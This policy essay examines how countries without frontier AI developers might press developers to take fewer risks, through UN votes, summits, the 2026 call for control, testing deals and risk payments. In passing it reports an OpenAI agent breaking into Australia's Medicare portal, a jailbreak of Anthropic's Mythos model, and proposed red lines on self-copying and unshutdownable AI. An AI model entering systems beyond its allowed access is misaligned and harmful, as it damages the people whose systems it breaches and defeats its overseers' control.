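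The campaign attracts wide support partly because it does not endorse any particular red line. The examples it gives include bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission and on systems that people cannot shut down. The agent that entered the Medicare portal probably crossed neither line, since there is no sign that it copied itself or that OpenAI could not have stopped it. Negotiators would have to decide whether such a break-in should count as crossing a red line, and developers would then have much more reason to object.

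A developer state can vote against a red line in the Assembly even when both developer states have accepted it. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. A year later the United States voted against the resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. The United States may have objected more to the Assembly making demands about its nuclear forces than to the principle, but such objections are still a problem for a campaign that relies on the Assembly.

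### Does a majority matter if Washington refuses?

President Trump told the Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Sceptics of the UN can point to the American embargo on Cuba as evidence that the Assembly's votes usually don't change the policy of a country that rejects them. The Assembly has called for an end to the embargo almost every year since 1992, by 187 votes to 2 in 2024 and, after American lobbying, by 165 to 7 in 2025, but the embargo stayed in place.

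The Assembly's work on outer space shows that its resolutions can lead to binding law, at least when the most powerful countries support them. In 1963 it unanimously adopted principles for the use of space and called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union supported both resolutions from the start, and both countries joined the 1967 treaty that made them binding. The Assembly helped turn the superpowers' agreement into law for everyone, but it did not have to overcome their opposition.

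The two tests for a threat explain why outsiders vote readily but gain little. A country gives up almost nothing by voting and seldom faces retaliation, so K and R are small. H is also small because a developer state loses nothing by being outvoted. Companies have slightly more to lose, but only if the governments that vote against them act on the vote at home, because companies want to sell to those governments.

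Countries without frontier developers would therefore get the most from a resolution that they could carry out without the United States. For example, the Assembly could recommend that every member require companies selling AI in its market to report serious incidents within 48 hours, using the panel's definition of loss of control. If the United States voted against the resolution, other members could still pass the same law, and the United States would find it harder to portray that law as one country's attack on its companies.

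## Summits, leaders' declarations and the refusal of legitimacy

A developer state that loses a vote in the General Assembly can carry on as before. Outsiders can also attack its legitimacy, the belief among those affected that it has the right to do what it does. National leaders could declare that nobody has the right to put their populations at risk without asking them.

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd identified three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and the belief that one ought to obey. The third reason is legitimacy, and it reduces rule-makers' need for threats and payments. The lawyer Thomas Franck asked in *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990) why states mostly keep rules that nobody enforces. He thought states felt a pull to comply when they believed the rule-makers had followed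 a proper process. The pull is stronger if the rule is clear, has marks of authority such as ceremony or long use, applies consistently, and fits the accepted ways of making rules.

Franck and Hurd wrote about rules and institutions. An AI developer makes no rules for Norway or Kenya, but it relies on people there to buy its products, host its data centres and leave it largely unregulated. If people there stopped believing it had the right to take risks, it would have to bargain for cooperation that it now gets easily.

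### Who could make a developer pay

American voters matter most, because they elect the officials who can bind American developers. Foreign leaders can influence these voters only indirectly, and their attempts could provoke a backlash, as Leicht warns foreign regulation could.

Staff are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading technology companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. This was not much of a protest against employers, since the request was to the government and Anthropic's chief executive also signed it.

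Investors can sell their shares, as the Dutch pension fund ABP did with makers of nuclear weapons, though others will buy them if they expect a profit. In court, a declaration by many governments that developers should test their models could help a victim argue that a company that skipped testing was careless, though it would be weak evidence compared with a law. Public buyers are the only group that outsider governments control directly. A ministry can refuse to buy a model without waiting for a treaty, although its staff then cannot use it.

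### When a refusal worked

Hurd later studied a case in which weak states got a concession from strong ones this way. In 1992 the UN Security Council banned flights to and from Libya, which had refused to hand over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya offered a trial in a neutral country, but the United States and Britain refused. For years Libyan diplomats told other governments that the sanctions were unfair. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the flight ban that September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August the two countries agreed to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands.

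African governments could do little direct harm to the United States, but the sanctions depended on their cooperation, and they set a date on which they would stop cooperating. They also asked for something Washington and London could accept, since both wanted a trial. Similarly, an AI developer would take a refusal of legitimacy more seriously if governments said which contract or data centre they would withdraw, and when.

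### From Bletchley to Geneva

Since 2023 governments have met at a series of AI summits, all in countries without a frontier developer. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* describes how the theme moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park to development and inclusion in New Delhi.

| Summit | Main subject | Who endorsed the declaration | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
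| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, access and sustainability | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | United States, Britain |
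| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and access | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | None among the leading AI powers |

At the Bletchley summit, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Companies made the most specific promise of the summit series at the Seoul summit, where sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to set risk limits and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within them. The promise was voluntary, and each company set its own limits.

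In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and France announced €109 billion of investment in AI. Norway, which later co-wrote the 2026 call for control, joined a coalition on sustainable AI at the summit (Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI*, 2025). In New Delhi, the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each announced plans to invest about $100 billion. Hosts without a frontier developer have good reason to seek such investment, and developers are more likely to bring it to a summit that does not accuse them of recklessness.

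The declarations gained more signatures as they became easier to accept. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration but endorsed the New Delhi one a year later, although its opposition to global governance of AI had not weakened.

The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists the summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and its priorities as prosperity and trustworthy use. Switzerland has budgeted about 6 million francs and will save money by not holding a meeting of heads of state and government, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. Ministers can still reach agreements there, but leaders will have less reason to offer concessions in time for the summit.

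### Has an outsider refused to sign in order to press a developer?

No country without a frontier developer is known to have stayed away from a summit, or withheld its signature, to make a developer take fewer risks. Britain came closest when it refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, complaining that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. But it was objecting to a French draft and demanded nothing from any company. It also refused alongside the United States, so critics suspected it of trying to please Washington.

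Boycotting these summits would also hurt the host more than the AI developers. If Kenya had stayed away from the New Delhi summit, it would have embarrassed India and barely affected OpenAI. The host has a better option because it controls the guest list. Switzerland could give places on the main stage only to companies that had published their risk limits and reported their serious incidents. Executives can do without a speech in Geneva, so the threat is small, but it is easy to carry out and does not require other governments to agree.

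### The call for control of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published a joint call for control of frontier AI. Days earlier Støre had said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), in Norwegian). He recruited other leaders by text message. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, replied within ten minutes that Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report.

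The official text, the Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
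3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors rely on binding agreements, whereas the call has no legal force and names no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). The first demand is also unclear about who would make testing mandatory. If companies write the protocols, they can also change them. The call is weak by Franck's standard of clarity.

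Reports disagree about the number of signatories partly because some count leaders and others count countries. The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed:

- **Europe:** Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain and the European Commission
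- **Asia, the Middle East and Oceania:** Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa and the Americas:** Kenya, South Africa and Canada

The call stayed open for endorsement, and the version the Dutch government published a day later listed 21 countries, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). She names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed, and the Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) adds South Korea to them.

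The 20 countries produce about 15% of world output and have 6% of the world's population. Counting every EU member would raise these shares to roughly 25% and 10%, still short of the population threshold in the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty. The list includes the Netherlands and Germany but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, so it covers only part of the chip supply chain.

Anthony Albanese signed two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach. The second demand, for shared incident reports, addressed that problem, but the signatories did not promise to stop buying from a company that refused to report. The leaders of 2026 announced only what others should do, unlike the African governments of 1998, which had said what they themselves would stop doing.

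Developers had little reason to resist the call. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both argued for international rules at the UN that same week, so they could agree with much of it while the White House rejected it. The call may even have helped them, because a company that publicly asks for regulation looks more responsible without having to delay a model.

In early October, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. This requirement overlaps with the second demand, but the attacks by OpenAI's agents and the domestic pressure they caused explain it at least as well as the call does. A report to Washington also may not reach the country whose systems an agent has entered.

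### What Washington and Beijing arrange without others

Four days after the call, the United States and China announced their own arrangement. The White House described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which match closely except that Beijing calls the talks an AI dialogue.

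The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but the United States and China have not said which AI incidents would justify a warning. On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The United States and China had not signed the leaders' call, which asked for testing and incident reports for everyone, but they were discussing both in private.

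Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that a person should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without one, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips.

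Trump and Xi also met Russia's Vladimir Putin for about 90 minutes. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) lists nuclear risks, UN reform, energy and the International Criminal Court among the subjects of their joint declaration, but not AI. The meeting unnerved smaller countries, which feared the three would divide the world into spheres of influence (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026)). The columnist Gideon Rachman called the meeting "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling" in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026).

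The great powers have so far settled very little on AI without other countries. The danger for those countries comes later, if the United States and China agree on what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold" and then present their definitions to everyone else. The Tribune therefore urges India to influence those definitions now, while the two powers are competing for its market. China is also promoting a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, but India has stayed out of it.

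### Influence through testing

An outsider can also influence developers by offering something they want, such as a safety test that customers and governments trust. If G is the value of that service to the developer, the earlier condition for giving way becomes

q × H + G > C

Suppose a developer loses 3 points when a test delays a release, but gains 4 from a trusted result because banks and hospitals buy sooner. The developer will accept the test without any threat, so Washington has nothing to punish. But if the testers recommend holding the model back, and doing so would lose the developer 10 points, the 4-point gain is too small and the developer can ignore them.

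Britain has gone furthest with this approach. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1 (LBC, *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). The administration reversed its decision in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Asked how long the access would last, he said that a country reliant on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

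The British government may be keeping quiet to protect this access. It did not join the September call while its access was in doubt. But its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered to be an "honest broker" and wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common global standards, so he may have wanted to lead his own initiative. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain could coordinate the middle powers while leading on AI security. That would be easier if its testers did not depend on Washington's permission.

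*Brokerage in the Black Box* makes a more ambitious case for South Korea, Singapore and India. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so trust has to come from audits and certificates. Medicine regulators likewise relied on clinical trials and monitoring without always knowing why a drug worked. The United States and China also cannot easily check each other's claims, so a country that both trust could do so for them.

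Singapore fits this role best. It has published a testing framework, AI Verify, and matched it to American government guidance so that companies can use one set of checks for both. In 2025 it brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit and has a safety institute and an AI law, but it relies on American troops, so Beijing might not accept its findings. Neither country has yet verified a claim by one developer state for the other.

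In 1976 Sweden persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of scientists to work out how a worldwide network of earthquake sensors could detect secret nuclear explosions. The group tested its methods for years while the superpowers were unwilling to ban all nuclear tests, so a workable monitoring system was largely ready when negotiations on a ban began in 1994. Singapore could prepare for an AI agreement in the same way, for example by developing a method to confirm how much computing power a training run used without revealing the model.

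## Paying countries to accept the risk

Developers and their governments could pay countries without frontier AI developers for the risk those countries already bear. Proposals of this kind often use the term "benefit sharing", which means giving these countries part of the gains from frontier AI. But sharing gains with countries is different from compensating them for risk, and a government that asks for one may receive the other.

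| Payment | When it falls due | What determines its size |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for harm done | After an accident | The damage |
| Payment for risk borne | While the danger lasts, even if nothing goes wrong | The chance of harm and the value of what people could lose |
| Share of profits | When a developer earns enough | The profits |
| Access to the technology | When there is a useful model | What the recipient can do with it |

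In the example of 61 countries, these payments have very different effects on how much risk the developer state takes. Suppose every outsider could refuse a step until the developer state compensated it for its expected loss. At the second step, each outsider expects to lose 0.3 points and gain 0.25, so it would ask for 0.05. Together the sixty outsiders would ask for 3 points, less than the 9.7 the step is worth to the developer state. At the third step they would ask for 39 points, but the step is worth only 9.1 to the developer state. It would therefore stop after two steps, which is the best point for the world as a whole.

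Sharing the gains has a weaker effect. If the developer state gave half of its gains to the outsiders, it would keep 5 points from each step, so it would refuse the fifth, where its expected loss is 8.1. The combined chance of catastrophe would fall from almost 12% to about 4%. The outsiders would gain a little more from each step, so they would accept two steps instead of one. Cheaper access to models would hardly change the developer state's decision unless providing it cost that state a lot.

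### The price of a 0.1% chance of death

Suppose a new model adds a 0.1% chance of death for everyone in a country of 50 million people, or 50,000 expected deaths. Governments often put a monetary value on such risks using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay for small improvements in safety. If people would each pay $2,000 to remove a 0.1% chance of death, a thousand of them would together pay $2 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the country should receive $100 billion, or $2,000 per person.

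The answer depends heavily on the value chosen. American transport officials use about $13 million, while a poor country might use less than $1 million because its people have less to spend on safety. Estimates of the danger vary at least as much:

| Added chance of death | $0.5 million per life | $2 million per life | $13 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $65 billion |
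| 0.1% | $25 billion | $100 billion | $650 billion |
| 1% | $250 billion | $1 trillion | $6.5 trillion |

If each country used its own value for a life, a developer would owe a Norwegian far more than a Kenyan for the same risk. At a single value of $2 million per life, a developer would owe the roughly 6.5 billion people outside the United States and China $13 trillion for a 0.1% chance of killing them all. That is more than 40% of US annual GDP and almost 200 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

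The figure could be right even though no developer could pay it. If a 0.1% chance of killing everyone is a fair estimate, the harm that a developer imposes on other people could be far larger than its revenue. The figure may even be too low, because people usually ask for more to accept a new danger than they would pay to remove an old one, and because counting only the 50,000 expected deaths leaves out the loss of a country's institutions and future generations. But if the model helped doctors prevent as many deaths as it was expected to cause, the payment could be close to zero.

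Paying after a catastrophe would not work. If all 50 million people died, compensation at $2 million each would come to $100 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year. If the catastrophe were global, nobody would be left to pay or collect the money. Compensation afterwards therefore suits events like the Medicare breach, but a developer would have to pay for the risk of extinction in advance. The recipients would benefit from the money only while they survived. They could spend some of it on protection, such as detecting new diseases or securing hospital computers, though that might do little against an AI system that people could no longer control.

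### What the proposals would pay

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known plan for sharing profits. An AI company would promise in advance to donate a significant part of any profits above a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law permits such a promise. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe traced the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

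If the clause took a fifth of profits above 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year, a company that earned $2 trillion would donate $160 billion. Alphabet, which earned about $130 billion in 2025, would owe nothing. The promise has a low expected cost for companies because most of them will never earn so much. It also does little for outsiders who face the danger now, since a company could cause a catastrophe long before its profits reached the threshold.

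Other writers propose transfers between states. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes: sharing resources such as computing power and data, sharing access to models, and sharing the money that AI earns. It recommends starting by providing poorer countries with basic digital infrastructure and useful applications, which carry little danger. It warns that wider access could put dangerous capabilities in more hands and intensify competition between developers. Sharing money avoids much of the first problem, because a health ministry can use a grant without access to a powerful model.

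Several treaty drafts promise benefits in much vaguer terms. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), members would work "in good-faith" to spread the benefits of safe AI, but the article doesn't specify how much would be paid or by whom. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project to develop advanced AI, with benefits for every country that signs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an organisation that would provide the technology to countries poorly served by private firms, somewhat as international vaccine programmes buy in bulk for poor countries. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology, these proposals would reward states for joining but would not pay them for bearing risk.

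The Rome Declaration, which Nobel laureates and others adopted in July 2026, is even shorter on the subject. The text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold*, mentions "benefit-sharing mechanisms" once, as a way to reduce the dangers of an AI race, but doesn't explain who would pay, how much or on what terms. It also demands that developers be liable for their models' adherence to published principles. That is closer to compensation for harm, and a court could apply it more easily than a general wish for sharing, but the declaration doesn't bind any government.

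Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone, including people who did nothing to build advanced technologies, has a moral claim to material benefits from them. They give five grounds: human rights, the duty to help others, the luck of where people are born, humanity's shared store of knowledge, and the injustice of global economic rules. They treat this claim as separate from control of the risks and from a say in how the technology is governed. On their view, Kenya would deserve a share of the gains even if AI were perfectly safe, so it could accept that share and still ask for payment or caution because of the danger.

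### What developers have paid or promised

No developer or developer state is publicly known to have paid another country for its exposure to an AI catastrophe. OpenAI has apologised for the Medicare breach but announced no compensation. Its charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and in October 2025 the foundation that controls the company committed $25 billion to work on health and on protecting society from AI's dangers. The foundation chooses which projects to fund, and no government is entitled to any of the money.

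Outsiders already get some access to AI through the market. Dennis and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are available in most countries, and accept that deliberate sharing may be unnecessary if AI's benefits spread quickly without it. But people without electricity, computers or good internet connections will gain much less. The Gulf states have obtained chips and contracts, but in exchange for investments and political concessions.

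### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia has come closer than any AI proposal to obliging companies to give something in return for what poorer countries provide. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a network of laboratories that study influenza viruses. For decades countries freely sent in samples, which the laboratories used to track the disease and prepare vaccines. According to Hong's *Viral Sovereignty*, Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu between July 2005 and December 2007, more than any other country, and 81% of the patients died.

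In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending its H5N1 samples to the WHO. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that the decision came after an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the vaccines.

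Indonesia had unusually good leverage. Influenza viruses change constantly, so laboratories can't rely on old stocks, and no other country could supply the strains spreading in Indonesia. Experts feared an imminent pandemic at the time and thought these samples crucial (Jakob 2020, *Norm Conflicts in Global Health*). Withholding them also cost almost no money, unlike an export ban on cobalt or lithography machines.

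The United States argued that international health rules obliged every country to share samples without preconditions, but the rules mention "public health information" and do not expressly require countries to share samples. Indonesia relied partly on a treaty that gives states control over the genetic resources in their territory. Fidler finds this argument unconvincing, because the treaty was meant to help countries conserve plants and animals, whereas Indonesia was trying to get rid of the virus. He still concludes that the episode showed other governments how useful withholding samples could be.

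In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, make and store vaccines. Indonesia did not change its position. In May the WHO's member states agreed to negotiate fairer sharing of both viruses and vaccines, and in 2011 they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under its contracts, vaccine makers that receive samples typically promise the WHO at least 10% of their output during a pandemic, as donations or at affordable prices, according to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*.

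By 2026 the framework had collected $350 million and supported 86 countries, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. This comes to about $4 million per country over fifteen years, slightly more than the $3 million average in the offer that had failed to persuade Indonesia. The right to vaccines was a more valuable gain, and the WHO has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. It hasn't yet had to collect these vaccines, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. In an emergency, governments might stop factories on their territory from exporting them.

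The framework covers physical samples, while genetic sequence data follow separate rules, as *Navigating the policy landscape* explains, so a company that can work from a sequence may not need the sample that triggers the contract. AI agreements could have a similar gap. A government that sold access to its hospital records, for example, would need a contract that also covered models trained on copies of the data.

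Countries without frontier AI developers have few inputs as hard to replace as Indonesia's disease samples. Developers want data in local languages, but they can train without most of it. The nearest equivalent may be evidence from an AI incident, since only the victim holds its own server logs. But if Australia refused to share such logs until someone paid, other countries would learn less about the danger. Indonesia created the same problem by withholding samples, which made it harder to track a disease that could kill people everywhere, including in Indonesia.

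Since 2021 governments have tried to extend the bargain to other diseases, but they remain divided over enforceable contracts. In November 2026 they aimed to finish the rules by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* names the EU, Norway, Canada and Australia among the richer governments resisting developing countries' demands. These governments are themselves outsiders in AI, and would find it awkward to insist on binding payments from American developers while resisting binding obligations for their own drug companies.

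### What happened when Switzerland offered money

In the early 1990s, the village of Wolfenschiessen was one of the sites Switzerland was considering for burying nuclear waste. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) tested whether payment would make residents more willing to accept a site. Interviewers asked 305 people whether they would agree to a repository in their community, and 50.8% said yes. When the interviewers repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year, support fell to 24.6%.

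The size of the offer made no difference. People who refused were offered more, up to $8,700, and only one changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that in a second survey, of 206 residents elsewhere, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4% when payment was offered. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that many people had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty and that money weakened this motive, an effect economists call crowding out. A later research review co-written by Frey found that payment can also strengthen moral motives.

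The interviews were hypothetical, and the same people answered both questions, so some may have changed their answers because they thought the offer was a test or a bribe. The result was different in a real vote in 1994, when 63% of Wolfenschiessen's voters supported hosting the company that would build and run the repository. By then there was an agreement to pay the village 3.5 million francs a year for forty years, and to give the canton's electricity company free power worth about the same, according to Année Politique Suisse. The money didn't prevent the village from agreeing, although it went to the community and not directly to each resident.

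The canton rejected the project in June 1995, with 52.5% against, according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*. It rejected a smaller test project in 2002, with 57.5% against, while the village, which stood to gain money, was again in favour (Nuclear Engineering International). In 2011 almost 80% of the canton's voters opposed a repository. More people lived close enough to feel endangered than would have gained most from the project. An AI developer that paid a few friendly governments would face the same opposition from the neighbouring countries it didn't pay.

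The crowding-out result may apply less to AI. The Swiss residents were deciding whether to accept waste that their own country had produced and had to put somewhere. People in Kenya probably feel no civic duty to bear a risk for OpenAI's shareholders, so payment would crowd out less goodwill. Payment might even increase goodwill. *Donor Leverage and Access to Bird Flu Vaccines* links Indonesia's claim to research on blood donation, and argues that people who give freely come to expect a share once somebody else profits from the gift.

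### Consent and silence

Even if a payment is generous, it is unclear who has the right to accept it. Swiss voters could refuse the repository, but a government can take money for a risk its citizens never agreed to. A dictator might keep the money while everyone shared the risk. Children and people not yet born cannot consent at all. Defenders of payment can reply that governments routinely accept risks for their citizens, for example by building dams or joining military alliances, and that the developer imposes the risk whether or not anyone pays.

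That reply supports payment as compensation, but it doesn't show that accepting the money means consenting to the risk. A government could take the payment while stating that it had not agreed to the risk and would still press for more testing. The developer would value the payment more if it ended the government's complaints.

The Marshall Islands show how bad such a bargain can be. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, it paid the islanders $150 million to settle all claims from the tests, before anyone knew the full extent of the damage. A tribunal set up under the agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, which the settlement fund could not pay.

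A government that depends on the payments may stay silent even without such a clause. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. If a developer paid a tenth of a country's health budget, ministers would hesitate to vote against the developer's home government at the UN. A common fund would reduce this pressure if it had fixed rules and no single donor could stop its payments. The influenza framework partly works this way, because companies owe their contributions to the WHO instead of to individual ministries.

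### Making payment depend on safety

Many plans attach safety conditions to benefits, usually for the recipients. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources could persuade states without frontier developers to join an agreement. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying benefits to compliance with safety protocols. Such rules may prevent dangerous projects from spreading to new countries, but the American and Chinese companies that create most of the risk would need conditions of their own.

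Outsiders could instead pay developer states to stop. In the example, the third, fourth and fifth steps together are worth 18.3 points to the developer state. If sixty outsiders split that sum, each would pay about 0.3 points and avoid an expected net loss of almost 11. In theory, everyone would gain, and the developer state would stop at the same point as if it had to pay for the risk. But each outsider would prefer to let the others pay, and a developer could threaten a reckless project to collect money for cancelling it. With two developer states, the payment would also have to stop both.

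In 2007, Ecuador similarly offered to leave a large oil field under a national park untouched if other countries gave it $3.6 billion, about half the expected income from the oil. By 2013 it had received only about $13 million, and it allowed drilling. Governments might be more willing to pay to prevent their own destruction than to protect a rainforest, but they would first have to believe in the danger.

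A fee that fell when a developer took precautions would avoid some of these problems. The full price for the 6.5 billion people outside the developer states was $13 trillion. Outsiders could charge only one ten-thousandth of that, or $1.3 billion for each new frontier model, and halve the fee for models that an independent body had tested before release. A developer would then save $650 million by waiting for the test, slightly more than the $560 million that a month's delay would cost Anthropic on the earlier assumptions. The fee could therefore change the company's decision even though it would compensate outsiders for almost none of the risk.

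The discount should depend on the test results, because a developer that paid for a test and ignored its findings would be no safer. Testers would have to estimate very small chances of disaster, unless they based the fee on simpler facts, such as whether the developer had fixed a dangerous capability. Outsiders would probably have to make the fee a condition of selling in their markets, since developers have no other reason to pay it. The US government would then see a charge that fell almost entirely on American companies, much like the digital services taxes it has fought with tariff threats. A refundable deposit might be easier to defend, because a company that passed the test would get all its money back.

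## Whether outsiders use leverage to cut risk or to keep access

A government with enough leverage to win concessions from Washington or an AI company would have to choose between asking developers to take fewer risks and asking that its own hospitals, companies and armed forces keep access to the best models. In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users, and most of the foreign governments that responded asked for access.

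### Why one lever rarely wins both

A developer state gives in to a demand when it expects to lose more by refusing than by complying. Suppose a group of chip suppliers could do the United States 10 points of harm, and Washington is certain they would if it refused their demands. The United States would lose 7 points by testing every model before release, and 6 by guaranteeing the suppliers equal access to its best models. The suppliers could win either demand alone. If they made both together, the United States would lose 13 points by complying, so Washington would refuse both.

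The choice can also be hard to reverse. If the suppliers promise steady deliveries in return for access, threatening to stop deliveries over testing would break that promise, and Washington could then withdraw the access. Conditions on market access are more flexible, because a government can apply them to each new model.

### The cut-off of June 2026

American allies had reason to feel secure at the start of June. Anthropic had recently given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most capable model, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a 2026 paper by Winter-Levy and two colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

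Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for the general public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons.

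Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found it. Anthropic said the technique had uncovered only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publicly explain its decision at the time, so foreign customers could not judge who was right.

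The legal basis was also new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive went beyond the government's authority.

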